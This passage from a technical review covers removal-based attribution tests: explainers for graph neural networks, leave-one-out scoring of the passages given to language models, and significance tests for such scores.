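Wang and colleagues ran experiments on three collections of graphs: the Mutag molecules, Reddit discussions on five topics, and scene graphs, which describe a photograph through relations such as "surfboard on water". They kept the top 10 per cent of edges and recorded how often the GNN gave the same answer as for the full graph. They tested CXPlain, which learns from the effects of removing inputs one at a time, but not Gem.

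| Graphs | RC-Explainer | CXPlain | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 98.6% | 86.8% | 67.4% (PGExplainer) |
| Reddit discussions | 47.2% | 27.9% | 30.0% (PGM-Explainer) |
| Scenes | 97.6% | 57.8% | 89.4% (Grad-CAM) |

PGM-Explainer learns a network of dependencies from randomly altered graphs, and Grad-CAM uses gradients. When Wang and colleagues averaged over all explanation sizes, RC-Explainer still scored highest on molecules and discussions, with areas under the accuracy curve of 0.964 and 0.521. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than RC-Explainer on scenes, with 0.917 against 0.901, perhaps because an object's appearance reveals more about a scene than its relations to other objects do.

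These are large gains, but the test suits RC-Explainer, whose reward includes a bonus for exactly what the test measures. The result for molecules also combines mutagenic molecules, where the method tended to pick out nitro groups, with non-mutagenic ones, where it tended to pick carbon–hydrogen bonds. Wang and colleagues consider the carbon–hydrogen bonds a sensible choice because the GNN would not call such fragments mutagenic. A few of these bonds are enough to preserve the non-mutagenic prediction, but they do not show why the GNN made that prediction for the whole molecule.

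Fragments also caused visible errors. In one surfing scene, the method first chose "surfboard on water", which almost recovered the prediction. It then added "footprint on sand", which was disconnected from the first edge and made the input less like a real scene. Wang and colleagues suggest that such off-distribution inputs explain why accuracy on scenes dropped steeply when the explanation grew from 10 to 20 per cent of the edges. They also found that the policy picks edges roughly at random after choosing the most influential ones, so the lower part of the ranking is uninformative.

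The policy network took about a quarter as long per molecule as GNNExplainer on small graphs. On the much larger Reddit graphs it took 11 times as long, because it has to score hundreds of candidate edges at every step.

### Scoring learned factors instead of edges

Lin and colleagues designed OrphicX to avoid Gem's assumption that edges are independent. They doubt this assumption partly because GNNs combine edges in nonlinear ways. They move the test to the latent space of a graph auto-encoder, where the encoder has compressed the nodes into short lists of numbers.

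Each node gets 16 numbers. Three are causal factors, which should influence the GNN's prediction, and the other 13 are "spurious" factors, which describe the rest of the graph. The decoder uses all 16 to reconstruct the graph, but only the three causal ones to select edges for the explanation. Edges that share a node also share that node's factors, so the method never has to score an edge in isolation. The encoder also receives the node attributes, such as the type of each atom, so it could distinguish j from k in the triangle, which Gem's explainer cannot do.

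OrphicX relies on an assumed causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which:

- The causal and spurious factors together determine the structure of the graph.
- The structure and the node attributes together determine the prediction.
- The node attributes also influence the factors.

The last of these assumptions makes the node attributes a confounder. Confounders do not affect a deletion test on a fixed model, but they are a problem here because the encoder calculates factors partly from the attributes instead of receiving them as inputs. Factors and attributes therefore vary together from graph to graph.

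### The backdoor adjustment

Lin and colleagues deal with the confounder by using the backdoor adjustment, a standard formula in causal inference. Write Z for the causal factors, X for the node attributes and y for the prediction. The formula is

P(y | do(Z)) = sum over X of P(y | Z, X) × P(X).

The term do(Z) means that the tester sets Z instead of just observing it. An ordinary conditional probability would replace P(X) with P(X | Z), which gives more weight to the attributes that usually accompany Z.

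Suppose that half of all molecules have a certain factor. Of these, 80 per cent are rich in nitrogen, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, so half of all molecules are rich in nitrogen. The table gives invented probabilities that the GNN predicts "mutagenic".

| | Rich in nitrogen | Low in nitrogen | Ordinary average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor present | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
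| Factor absent | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

With ordinary averages, the factor appears to raise the probability by 0.34. With adjusted averages, the increase is 0.10, which is the factor's effect among both kinds of molecule. The other 0.24 comes from nitrogen.

OrphicX then calculates the information flow from the factors to the prediction:

I(Z → y) = average over Z of the sum over y of P(y | do(Z)) × ln[P(y | do(Z)) / average of P(y | do(Z))].

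This is mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, computed with the adjusted probabilities. In the example, the mutual information is 0.066 with the ordinary probabilities and 0.0055 with the adjusted ones, so the adjustment removes most of the apparent influence.

Training maximises the information flow. It also penalises poor reconstruction of the original graph by the auto-encoder, explanations with many edges, and differences between the GNN's outputs for the explanation and the full graph.

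The adjustment has the same trade-off as shuffling a column in a table, with P(X) corresponding to ordinary shuffling and P(X | Z) to resampling conditional on the other inputs. To estimate the adjusted probabilities, OrphicX combines attributes from one graph with factors from another, which can give the GNN a molecule with the wrong atoms for its bonds. The method removes the effect of the attributes only if the GNN gives sensible outputs for such combinations. Each estimate averages 25,000 GNN outputs but uses only five sets of attributes.

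The result also depends on the diagram, since the formula adjusts only for the variables that the diagram treats as confounders. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025), which concerns training models to predict quantities from graphs, applies the same formula but treats the non-causal part of the graph as the confounder instead of the node attributes. OrphicX replaces the assumption that edges are independent with the assumptions that its diagram is right and that three numbers per node can separate what influences the prediction from what does not.

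### Testing the causal factors

Lin and colleagues checked the separation by adding random noise to the factors for the Mutag molecules and recording the GNN's accuracy.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise in the causal factors | Noise in the spurious factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.936 |
| 1.0 | 0.860 | 0.934 |
| 1.3 | 0.826 | 0.926 |

This removal test on factors shows that the GNN's accuracy depends far more on the three causal numbers than on the other 13. Training was supposed to produce that difference, so the experiment confirms that the training worked, but not that the factors correspond to anything a chemist would recognise.

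A second experiment tested whether the explanations still work when the confounder changes. Lin and colleagues sorted the molecules into two clusters by their node attributes, trained the explainer on the larger cluster and tested it on the smaller. With 70 per cent of the edges kept, the explanations preserved 67.1 per cent of the Mutag predictions, compared with 77.2 per cent in the original experiment, and 71.6 per cent of the NCI1 predictions, compared with 77.1 per cent. The gaps mostly shrank as more edges were kept, and with 90 per cent of the edges the NCI1 result was slightly better than the original. Lin and colleagues conclude that OrphicX is robust to the change. A drop of ten points is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, and without results for other methods on the same split, we can't tell whether the adjustment made the drop smaller.

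Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PAGE*, tested the information-flow term more directly by removing it from OrphicX's training objective. On BA-shapes, the artificial graph with attached houses, the explanations preserved just as many predictions without the term at four of five explanation sizes. With six edges, they preserved 73.5 per cent without it and 61.7 per cent with it. On the Mutag molecules, removing the term lowered the share of preserved predictions by at most 2.5 points, and raised it by 3.7 points when the explanations kept half the edges.

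PAGE also separates causal from other factors in an auto-encoder, but it replaces the sampling with a small network that learns to predict the GNN's output from the causal factors. It maximises ordinary mutual information and makes no backdoor adjustment. Its good results suggest that OrphicX's accuracy depends little on the adjustment. The adjustment may still be useful, because testing whether an explanation preserves predictions measures sufficiency and does not reveal whether the explainer has mistaken a confounder for a cause.

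### Why Gem's score fell from 93.4 to 64.7 per cent

The table shows how many predictions five-edge explanations preserved on BA-shapes in Gem's own paper, the OrphicX rerun and a later comparison.

| Method | Gem's paper (2021) | OrphicX's paper (2022) | PAGE's paper (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | 93.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 82.4% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| PGExplainer | 71.9% | 59.5% | 53.4% |
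| OrphicX | – | 82.4% | 61.7% |
| PAGE | – | – | 91.1% |

Neither Lin and colleagues' 2021 paper nor the OrphicX paper, which shares some of its authors, explains the difference. Both report the same GNN accuracy and the same split of 300 training, 50 test and 50 validation nodes. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer also scored lower in the second paper, which suggests a shared cause, such as a newly trained GNN or a different selection of test nodes. But Gem's score fell by far the most, so its own training may also have turned out differently.

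The test was probably small. Gem's scores in the OrphicX paper are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests that only 34 nodes were scored. A fall from 93.4 to 64.7 per cent would then be a difference of about ten nodes, which is still too many to explain by the chance selection of test nodes.

The third column does not resolve this, because several of Qiu and colleagues' baseline results, including all of Gem's on the Mutag molecules, are identical to those in the OrphicX paper. The second 64.7 may therefore be copied rather than newly measured. In every column the paper's own method comes first, and both Gem and OrphicX scored more than 20 points lower in the next paper. Testers should compare these methods on the GNN they are testing rather than rely on published rankings.

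### Measuring the interactions themselves

*GISExplainer*, the 2024 method that insists on connected explanations, also adds one edge at a time. It scores a set of edges by how strongly they interact. For two edges, a and b, the interaction is

interaction = output with both − output with a alone − output with b alone,

with the output for an empty graph set to zero. The table compares this with the other two tests.

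| How the edges work | Deleted from the pair | Added one after the other | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either edge is enough | 0, 0 | 1, then 0 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 1, 1 | 0, then 1 | +1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0 |

The interaction is negative for redundant edges and positive for edges that need each other. Deletion and addition each handle one of these cases badly. For larger groups, the method replaces the outputs in the formula with Shapley values. The importance of a subgraph is the sum of the absolute interactions of all its groups of two or more edges, so redundancy counts as much as cooperation.

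The last row of the table shows a drawback of scoring only interactions. Two edges that each supply half the evidence have no interaction, so they add nothing to the subgraph's importance. The first edge chosen also cannot score above zero, because one edge does not form a group.

GISExplainer saves time by treating the interaction of any unconnected group as zero. This assumption replaces the assumption of independence, but it is not always true. Two edges that don't touch can still carry messages that meet at a node between them a round later. Even with this shortcut, an explanation took 502 seconds on average on BA-shapes and 6,420 on PubMed, a network of citations between medical papers. The worst-case time doubles with each edge added to the explanation.

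The experiments tested necessity by removing the explanation and measuring how far the GNN's confidence fell. For a two-layer GCN on BA-shapes, removing GISExplainer's edges lowered confidence by 84.8 points and removing Gem's lowered it by 82.7, but GISExplainer had selected only 14 per cent of the edges and Gem 48 per cent. On Cora, another citation network, the falls were 18.2 points for GISExplainer and 10.8 for Gem. Each test used only 20 nodes.

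*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) calculates interactions between nodes exactly and skips the sets of nodes whose interaction must be zero. There are many such sets because message passing limits how far each node's influence spreads. For example, if a GNN has two rounds of message passing and its output is a sum over the nodes' final values, two nodes more than four edges apart never influence the same final value, so they cannot interact.

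Another successor, *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), recalculates node and edge probabilities for the current subgraph and uses both to sample the explanation's edges. Edges therefore depend on the nodes they share, which helps keep the explanation connected. This avoids the exponential computation needed to measure every interaction.

### Neural causal models

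Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, reject the Granger approach altogether. They argue that Granger causality shows that one variable helps predict another, but not which one is the cause. This objection applies to relations between nodes, but it has little force for the relation between an edge and a prediction, because the edge is an input to the model and the prediction cannot cause it.

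Their method, CXGNN, fits a neural causal model, a set of cause-and-effect equations in which each equation is a small neural network:

1. Choose a reference node and take all the nodes within a set number of steps.
2. Assume that the reference node's label results from hidden effects of these nodes and of the edges that join them to it.
3. Train the neural networks to predict the label from randomly drawn values of those effects.
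4. Record the node's "expressivity", which for labels of 0 and 1 is the predicted probability of a 1.
5. Repeat for every node, and return the neighbourhood of the node with the highest expressivity.

CXGNN replaces the assumption that edges are independent with the assumptions that the explanation is the neighbourhood of a single node and that causes follow the edges of the graph.

Behnam and Wang tested it on artificial graphs, made by attaching a house, grid or ring to a random network (BA) or a binary tree. The table shows how often each method returned exactly the attached shape, over 500 graphs of each kind.

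| Graph | CXGNN | RC-Explainer | OrphicX | Gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA and house | 100% | 100% | 39% | 0.8% |
| BA and grid | 44% | 0% | 43% | 6% |
| BA and ring | 67.6% | 49.6% | 5% | 6% |
| Tree and house | 99.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Tree and ring | 61.2% | 0% | 21% | 1.2% |
| Tree and grid | 46% | 0% | 33% | 1% |

This comparison is much less favourable to CXGNN than it looks. CXGNN trains on the node labels, which on these graphs are 1 for nodes in the attached shape and 0 for all others, so it is trained on the same answers it is tested on. Its training also never runs the GNN, so two GNNs that gave the same labels for different reasons would get the same explanation.

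Exact matching is also a harsh standard for methods that return too many edges. On the first kind of graph, Gem's explanations contained 98 per cent of the house's nodes on average, but only 39 per cent of their nodes belonged to the house. For two collections of molecules, Behnam and Wang report matches of 67 and 75 per cent for CXGNN under a looser rule, which counts an explanation as a match if it lies within the correct part and covers at least 60 per cent of it.

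### When the model has learned the wrong part

Comparing an explanation with a known shape is a good test only if the GNN relies on that shape. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) describes why it may not. In one data set, each graph represents an image of a handwritten digit, and some patches of the image merely correlate with the correct answer. The patches are easier to learn than the digit, so GNNs tend to use them. A faithful explanation of such a GNN would highlight the patches, but it would be counted as wrong on a benchmark that uses the digit as the correct explanation.

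An explainer can also introduce errors of its own. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that many interpretable graph methods remain highly susceptible to distracting subgraphs, particularly on a benchmark that plants them in the training data. The highlighted edges look the same whether the GNN or the explainer is at fault, but deleting them from the full graph helps to tell the two errors apart. If the prediction changes sharply, the GNN was probably using those edges, however irrelevant they seem. If it barely changes, either the explainer chose badly or other edges carry the same evidence, and keeping only the highlighted edges can help to decide which.

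*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compared methods that look for changes to a graph that would alter the prediction. Recent methods had improved on several measures, but none was consistently best across validity, efficiency, explanation size, minimality and closeness to the known shape.

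## Running the test on passages given to a language model

People often give a language model documents, such as search results or a company's annual report, along with a question. To find out which passages the answer depended on, a tester can delete one passage at a time and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. Researchers call this leave-one-out context attribution, where the context is the material supplied with the question. The tester leaves the model unchanged, so this is fixed-model removal. As with edges in a graph, passages that contain the same evidence can all score close to zero.

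### Leaving out one passage

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a passage s as

score = ln P(answer | question, all passages) − ln P(answer | question, all passages except s).

The formula uses the model's original answer, so the tester does not need to know the correct one. Papers on context attribution make the same comparison Granger did, though they do not always mention him.

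Suppose someone asks a model when a small town's library opened, and it answers "1974". Passages A and B give this year, and passage C describes the building. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Passages removed | Probability of "1974" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | – |
| A | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.96 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.06 | 2.77 |

When removed one at a time, passages A and B score almost as low as the irrelevant passage C, because the rule is "A or B" and the remaining passage is enough. Removing both shows that the answer depends heavily on what they state.

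A passage can also support an answer without having influenced it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the passages that caused the answer, from corroborative attribution, which identifies passages that support it. Removal tests measure contribution. If a model gives a wrong answer because it misread a passage, the passage contributed to the answer but does not corroborate it.

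Deleting a sentence usually leaves readable text, but it can change the meaning of other sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

### Making the test cheaper

A context of 100 sentences requires 101 runs of the model. Liu and colleagues combine three shortcuts:

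- Reuse earlier calculations. Deleting a sentence does not affect what the model calculates for the text before it. Reusing those results made the test about 1.6 times faster.
- Delete whole paragraphs first, then score individual sentences only in the paragraphs with the highest scores.
- Let a smaller model from the same family score the large model's answer. Sentence scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a model with 70 billion.

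Together, the shortcuts can make the test more than 300 times faster, and their results are closer to the exact scores than those of earlier methods.

The second shortcut assumes that the scores of a paragraph's sentences add up to roughly the score of the whole paragraph. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the summed scores and the paragraph scores had a correlation of 0.97. The assumption fails when facts are repeated. If A and B are in different paragraphs, deleting either paragraph barely changes the answer, so the method may discard both before it scores any sentences. If it discards only one, the remaining copy gets a high score that it would not get in the exact test.

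### Facts that appear in several places

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often facts are repeated in long documents with charts and tables. In 19.5 per cent of the questions they examined from the benchmark MMLongBench-Doc, a required fact also appeared outside the location the benchmark lists as evidence. This was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports, because these reports often give the same number in several statements. The language model Claude searched for the copies, but two human reviewers who checked a sample found that it had missed some, so the true overall share is probably higher, perhaps 30 per cent or more.

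They then tested the effect of removing a fact from one place or from all of them, using 157 facts they call fact units. Of these, 59 had copies elsewhere in the document, and 98 had no known copies and served as controls. Each model received six pages, which always included a copy if there was one. The researchers first masked only the listed evidence, then every known location of the fact. The table covers the facts that had copies and that the model got right when nothing was masked.

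| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with listed evidence masked | Still correct with all copies masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41 to 56 per cent of these answers, masking the listed evidence made no difference but masking every copy made the answer wrong. Masking random lines of the same total area had a much smaller effect. The samples are small and the researchers did not choose the facts at random, but the effect is large for all four models. It may be larger than the table shows, because some values remained visible in a figure or logo after masking.

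Masking one copy of a fact tests whether the answer needs that copy, and masking every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test shows which copy the model read.

Confusing the first two questions can make a system reject good answers. EVICT, a method for avoiding unsupported answers, masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if masking does not change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the listed evidence, this rule would withhold about 86 per cent of its correct answers about facts with copies, compared with 16 per cent for the controls.

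A removal test can also make a benchmark too easy if questions with repeated evidence are filtered out. DocAttriBench, a benchmark for locating evidence, was built by masking each element of a page and choosing as evidence the one whose removal made the answer least predictable. Ambiguous cases were filtered out, including those where information was repeated on the page. Yuan and colleagues compared the result with 145 of the original questions. The benchmark had kept 68 per cent of the questions whose evidence had no copy (78 of 115) but only 37 per cent of those whose evidence had one (11 of 30), so the share of questions with copies fell from 21 to 12 per cent.

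Yuan and colleagues did not have the filtering records, so they cannot be certain that the filter caused the gap, although the gap appeared for every type of evidence. A method that removes one region at a time will probably look better on this benchmark than on ordinary documents, because the benchmark contains fewer of the questions that such methods get wrong.

### Facts the model already knows

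A passage can score near zero even if no other passage repeats it. If the question had been about the Eiffel Tower, the model would probably have learned the opening date in training. Removing the only passage with the date might lower the probability of the answer from 0.96 to 0.94, a score of 0.02.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this effect by controlling what a model had learned. They collected 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three of the passages came from documents they used to train the model further, and three were based on documents they kept out of this training. They scored the passages with the model before and after the extra training.

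After the training, scores from three removal methods, AttriBoT, ContextCite and TracLLM, shifted downwards, and the order of the passages changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Extra training can also change a model in other ways, so new knowledge may not explain all of the reordering.

Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage supporting the correct answer should get the same score whether or not the model already knows the fact. A removal test cannot meet this standard, because a model that learned the fact in training can still answer without the passage, so the passage scores low. The low score is correct as a measure of necessity, but it can lead someone to discard a passage that readers need to check the answer.

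The scores also don't reliably show whether an answer came from the passages or from the model's training. Trinh and colleagues adapted the methods to label each passage as learned in training or available only in the context, and the labels were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a different test to find out where an answer came from. They replaced a number in every passage with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original number, it had relied on memory. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the answers the test could classify came from memory.

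They then measured how well leave-one-out scores could identify those answers, using the probability that a score ranks a random answer from memory above a random answer from the passages. Guessing would give 0.5. Leave-one-out scores achieved 0.54 to 0.67, and ContextCite achieved 0.51 on the one model they tested it on.

A model can take an answer from the passages even when it could have given the same answer without them. Qwen2.5-7B could have given 220 of its answers without any passages, but when the passages were altered, it followed them in 191 of these cases. A removal test would probably have given many of these passages low scores, even though the model was using them.

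The result of substitution depends on how plausible the false number is. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory in 4.6 per cent of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3 per cent when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. The tester also has to change every occurrence of the number. An earlier version of the experiment left the original numbers in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the apparent reliance on memory. The method covers only answers that contain a number, and it cannot show which of several copies the model used.

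Information in a passage can also be repeated earlier in the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." A removal test on the second sentence may find no source, because the first already gives the year of birth.

### Masking every copy

The most direct remedy for repeated facts is to remove all the copies together, as with groups of correlated columns. Benchmarks and users rarely have a list of copies, so Yuan and colleagues automated the search:

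1. A model that reads both images and text examines the region being tested and writes down the fact it provides, along with key strings such as a number or name.
2. The software searches the document for other blocks of text that contain those strings or resemble the fact.
3. The model checks whether each candidate states the same fact by itself.
4. The tester masks the original region and all the confirmed copies.

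For the three models with complete results, this reduced the share of answers that stayed correct from 76–86 per cent to 32–38 per cent. Masking every annotated copy in the same way reduced the share to 20–24 per cent. The automatic search found only about 55 per cent of the pages with copies, and about a third of the pages it selected contained no copies.

A simpler method skips step 3 and masks every block that contains a key string. Only 8 to 21 per cent of answers then stayed correct, but this method masked three times as much of the page, and most of the extra blocks were not copies. When an answer changes, the tester therefore can't be sure that the missing fact is the reason.

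A tester who cannot find every copy can keep only the selected passages and test whether they are sufficient. Trinh and colleagues did this with the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest for Qwen3-32B. Those three improved accuracy as much as all six passages together, but removing them lost only 44 per cent of that improvement. The removal test alone would have made them look much less useful.

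### Fitting a model to random deletions

ContextCite shares credit among copies without having to find them, because it deletes many sentences at once:

1. Create several versions of the context, keeping or deleting each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. Calculate the probability of the original answer for each version and convert it to log odds.
3. Fit a lasso that predicts the log odds from which sentences are present.
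4. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

In one example, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. A lasso suits this task because only a few sentences usually affect the answer.

In the library example, the log odds of "1974" are 3.18 with both copies, 2.94 with one and −2.75 with neither. Adding A raises the log odds by 0.23 when B is present and by 5.70 when B is absent. B is present half the time, so A's weight is the average of the two, 2.97, before the lasso shrinks it. B has the same weight, and the two weights add up to the full effect of adding both copies, 5.93. Shapley values would divide the credit the same way here.

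With more copies, their total credit falls short of the full effect. A copy makes a difference only if all the others are missing, so with four copies each receives about an eighth of the effect, and together they receive about half. Yuan and colleagues saw credit divide this way when they ran ContextCite on their documents. The listed evidence received about a third as much credit when the fact had copies as when it had none.

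A weighted sum cannot fully represent a rule under which either copy is enough. In the library example, the fitted line predicts a probability of 0.83 with one copy and 0.20 with neither, but the model's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.06. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such failures when many passages contain the same information, and suggest holding out some of the random deletions to test the fitted line's predictions. Known facts remain a problem, since deleting sentences cannot reveal a dependence on the context if the model can answer without it.

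### Giving duplicates less credit

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, consider it right for duplicates to score low. They argue that repeating a safety instruction five times should not make it look five times as important. Their method, RISE, calculates

contribution of passage i = I(passage i; model's next-token prediction | all other passages).

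This is the mutual information between passage i and the prediction, given the other passages. RISE then divides each contribution by the total. Like Granger's 1980 definition, it tests whether an item changes the probabilities once everything else is known.

Suppose a passage gives a shop's opening time as nine in half of many prompts and ten in the other half, and the model always repeats the time given. The passage's contribution is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If a second passage always gives the same time as the first, each passage's contribution is zero, because the model's answer can already be predicted from the other.

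This is a problem for one of the paper's examples, in which two people give the same correct directions to a café and a third gives wrong ones. Sengupta and colleagues want the explanation to credit mainly the first person. But the formula gives exact copies the same score, which they prove elsewhere is zero. They also state that adding a redundant passage leaves the scores of the original passages unchanged. This is false for an exact copy, since adding one in the shop example reduces the original's contribution from 0.69 to zero.

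The experiments do not show that RISE has a clear advantage over simpler methods. In 30 tests with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, RISE and leave-one-out scored the same on both reported measures. In another test, on 20 examples with repeated or paraphrased text, RISE scored 0.50 on an index of how much credit goes to duplicates, where lower is better. A removal method scored 0.73, but a simple method based on the model's attention weights scored 0.29.

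RISE's definition suits someone who wants to shorten a prompt by removing passages that add nothing. As with redundant columns, they should remove one passage at a time and recalculate the scores.

### Estimating every score with few runs

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the leave-one-out score of every token in a prompt without running the model separately for each one. The number of runs is proportional to √ln(1/ε) / ε, where ε controls the permitted error, and for long prompts it does not depend on the number of tokens. For ε = 0.01, it is about 215 times a constant.

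The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each token a dial that runs from 0, where the token is fully present, to 1, where it is deleted. Intermediate settings partly mask the token from the model's attention.
2. Calculate how the output responds to a small turn of each dial. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating such slopes, gives all of them at once.
3. Estimate how those slopes change as the dials turn further, using random combinations of dials. Average the results after discarding the most extreme.
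4. Identify the tokens with the most uncertain estimates, and calculate their scores exactly by deleting them one at a time.

The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", meaning that the higher-order effects estimated in step 3 shrink quickly. Otherwise, the output near 0 would be a poor guide to the output at 1. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this assumption in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and the algorithm estimated the scores accurately on a retrieval task. They also prove that no algorithm can work with substantially fewer runs if it receives the same kind of information from each one. Each run takes longer than an ordinary one because it also calculates slopes and higher-order effects.

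When passages repeat a fact, their exact leave-one-out scores are close to zero, so faster or more accurate estimates do not solve the problem. Suppose that passages A and B are copies, and that the output is 1 − ab, where a and b are 0 when the corresponding passage is present and 1 when it is deleted. Deleting only A leaves b at 0, so the output remains 1 and A scores zero. Deleting only B gives the same result. The output changes only when both a and b change. A leave-one-out score changes only one of them, so it can't detect this effect however precisely the algorithm estimates it.

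The algorithm can also treat a set of tokens as a single unit, so a tester who has already found the copies of a fact can group them and estimate the effect of deleting them together.

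## Checking the scores and the explanation

A high removal score can result from noise, and an explanation built from accurate scores can still mislead. The tester should first check that the rise in error is more than noise, and then that the explanation passes the test it was built for. The tester should also check whether unfamiliar inputs distorted the test, and then how well the explanation matches any structure already known to matter.

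### Errors in the two fitted models

A LOCO score compares two fitted models, and neither is the best possible model for its inputs. Suppose the best possible models have an expected squared error of 1.00 with an input and 1.10 without it, so the true score is 0.10. If the fitted full model has an error of 1.05 and the fitted reduced model has an error of 1.30, the estimated score is 0.25. If the fitted reduced model instead has an error of 1.12, the estimate is 0.07.

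Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, prove the general version:

estimated score − true score = excess error of the reduced model − excess error of the full model + sampling noise.

The excess error is how much worse a fitted model is than the best possible one. Sampling noise comes from having a limited number of test cases, and quadrupling that number roughly halves the noise. More test cases don't reduce the excess errors, which can shrink very slowly with more training data for flexible models such as neural networks. They count as errors only if the tester wants to know about the data. A bank that only wants to know about the two models it has trained can ignore them.

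One remedy is to train several models and average them, but it matters what the tester averages. Suppose one model's prediction is 1 too high and another's is 1 too low. Each has a squared error of 1, so the average of their errors is also 1, whereas the average of their predictions is exactly right. Paillard and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the predictions first and scoring the resulting ensemble. For LOCO with squared error, they find that this multiplies the error in the score, apart from sampling noise, by

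ρ + (1 − ρ)/B,

where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the error to 55 per cent of its former size. The formula is exact only if the error that averaging cannot remove is the same with and without the input.

They tried both approaches on 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, predicting body mass index from proteins in the blood. They narrowed 2,922 proteins to 50, then trained ten boosted-tree models. The ensemble of all ten explained 62 per cent of the variance, while the individual models explained 54 per cent on average. When they averaged the ten models' scores, the error bars for two proteins linked to insulin, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, largely overlapped zero. Scoring the ensemble gave clearer estimates for both.

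Fixed-model tests gain much less from this because the same model appears on both sides of the subtraction, so most of its excess error cancels. In the experiments, the two ways of averaging gave nearly the same results for conditional resampling.

### Significance tests

The simplest test uses the data split that Lei and colleagues introduced with LOCO. Suppose removing an input raises the loss by 0.05 on average over 400 test cases, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error is 0.4/√400 = 0.02, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.09. This test requires few assumptions about the models. However, the result applies only to these two trained models, and the test cases can't be used for training.

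The same calculation can fail if the tester wants to know whether an input adds any information at all. When an input is useless, the two models' predictions become more alike as the training data grow. The average difference in loss and its spread then both shrink towards zero, and a t-test divides the first by the second. *Semi-knockoffs* explains that this makes ordinary t-tests invalid here. Testers can fit the reduced model on separate data or widen the interval, but both remedies make real effects harder to detect. In a simulation with 300 cases and 50 inputs, using separate data still produced too many false positives.

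Minipatch ensembles provide intervals without splitting the data. For each case, the tester averages the predictions of all the models that did not train on it, and compares this with the average for the subset that also left out the column under test. The differences across all cases give the interval.

Cheng and Zheng's version samples promising columns more often. It needed a new proof because the sampling probabilities depend on the same cases that later provide the scores. Cheng and Zheng show that the intervals reach their stated coverage as the data grow, provided that the individual models' predictions are bounded and the ensemble's settings meet certain conditions. The guarantee applies only to predicting quantities.

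*Semi-knockoffs* tests any trained model on the data used to train it. For input j, it works as follows:

1. Predict input j from the other inputs.
2. Predict input j again, from the other inputs and the outcome.
3. For every case, make one substitute from each prediction by adding the prediction error of a randomly chosen case.
4. Run the trained model with each substitute and compare the two losses.

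If input j carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs give, knowing the outcome does not improve the prediction in step 2. Both substitutes then come from the same distribution, and they are equally likely to give the higher loss. If input j does carry extra information, the substitute made without the outcome tends to give the higher loss. For example, if it does so in 15 of 20 cases, the p-value is 0.02, because a fair coin tossed 20 times would give 15 or more heads about 2 per cent of the time.

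Someone who tests 50 useless inputs at the 5 per cent level should expect two or three false positives. A second version of the method therefore controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected inputs that are useless. It scores each input in such a way that a useless one is equally likely to score above or below zero. The number of large negative scores can then be used to estimate how many large positive ones are due to chance. If 20 inputs score above some threshold and one scores below the negative of that threshold, the estimated rate is (1 + 1)/20 = 10 per cent, where the extra 1 makes the estimate cautious.

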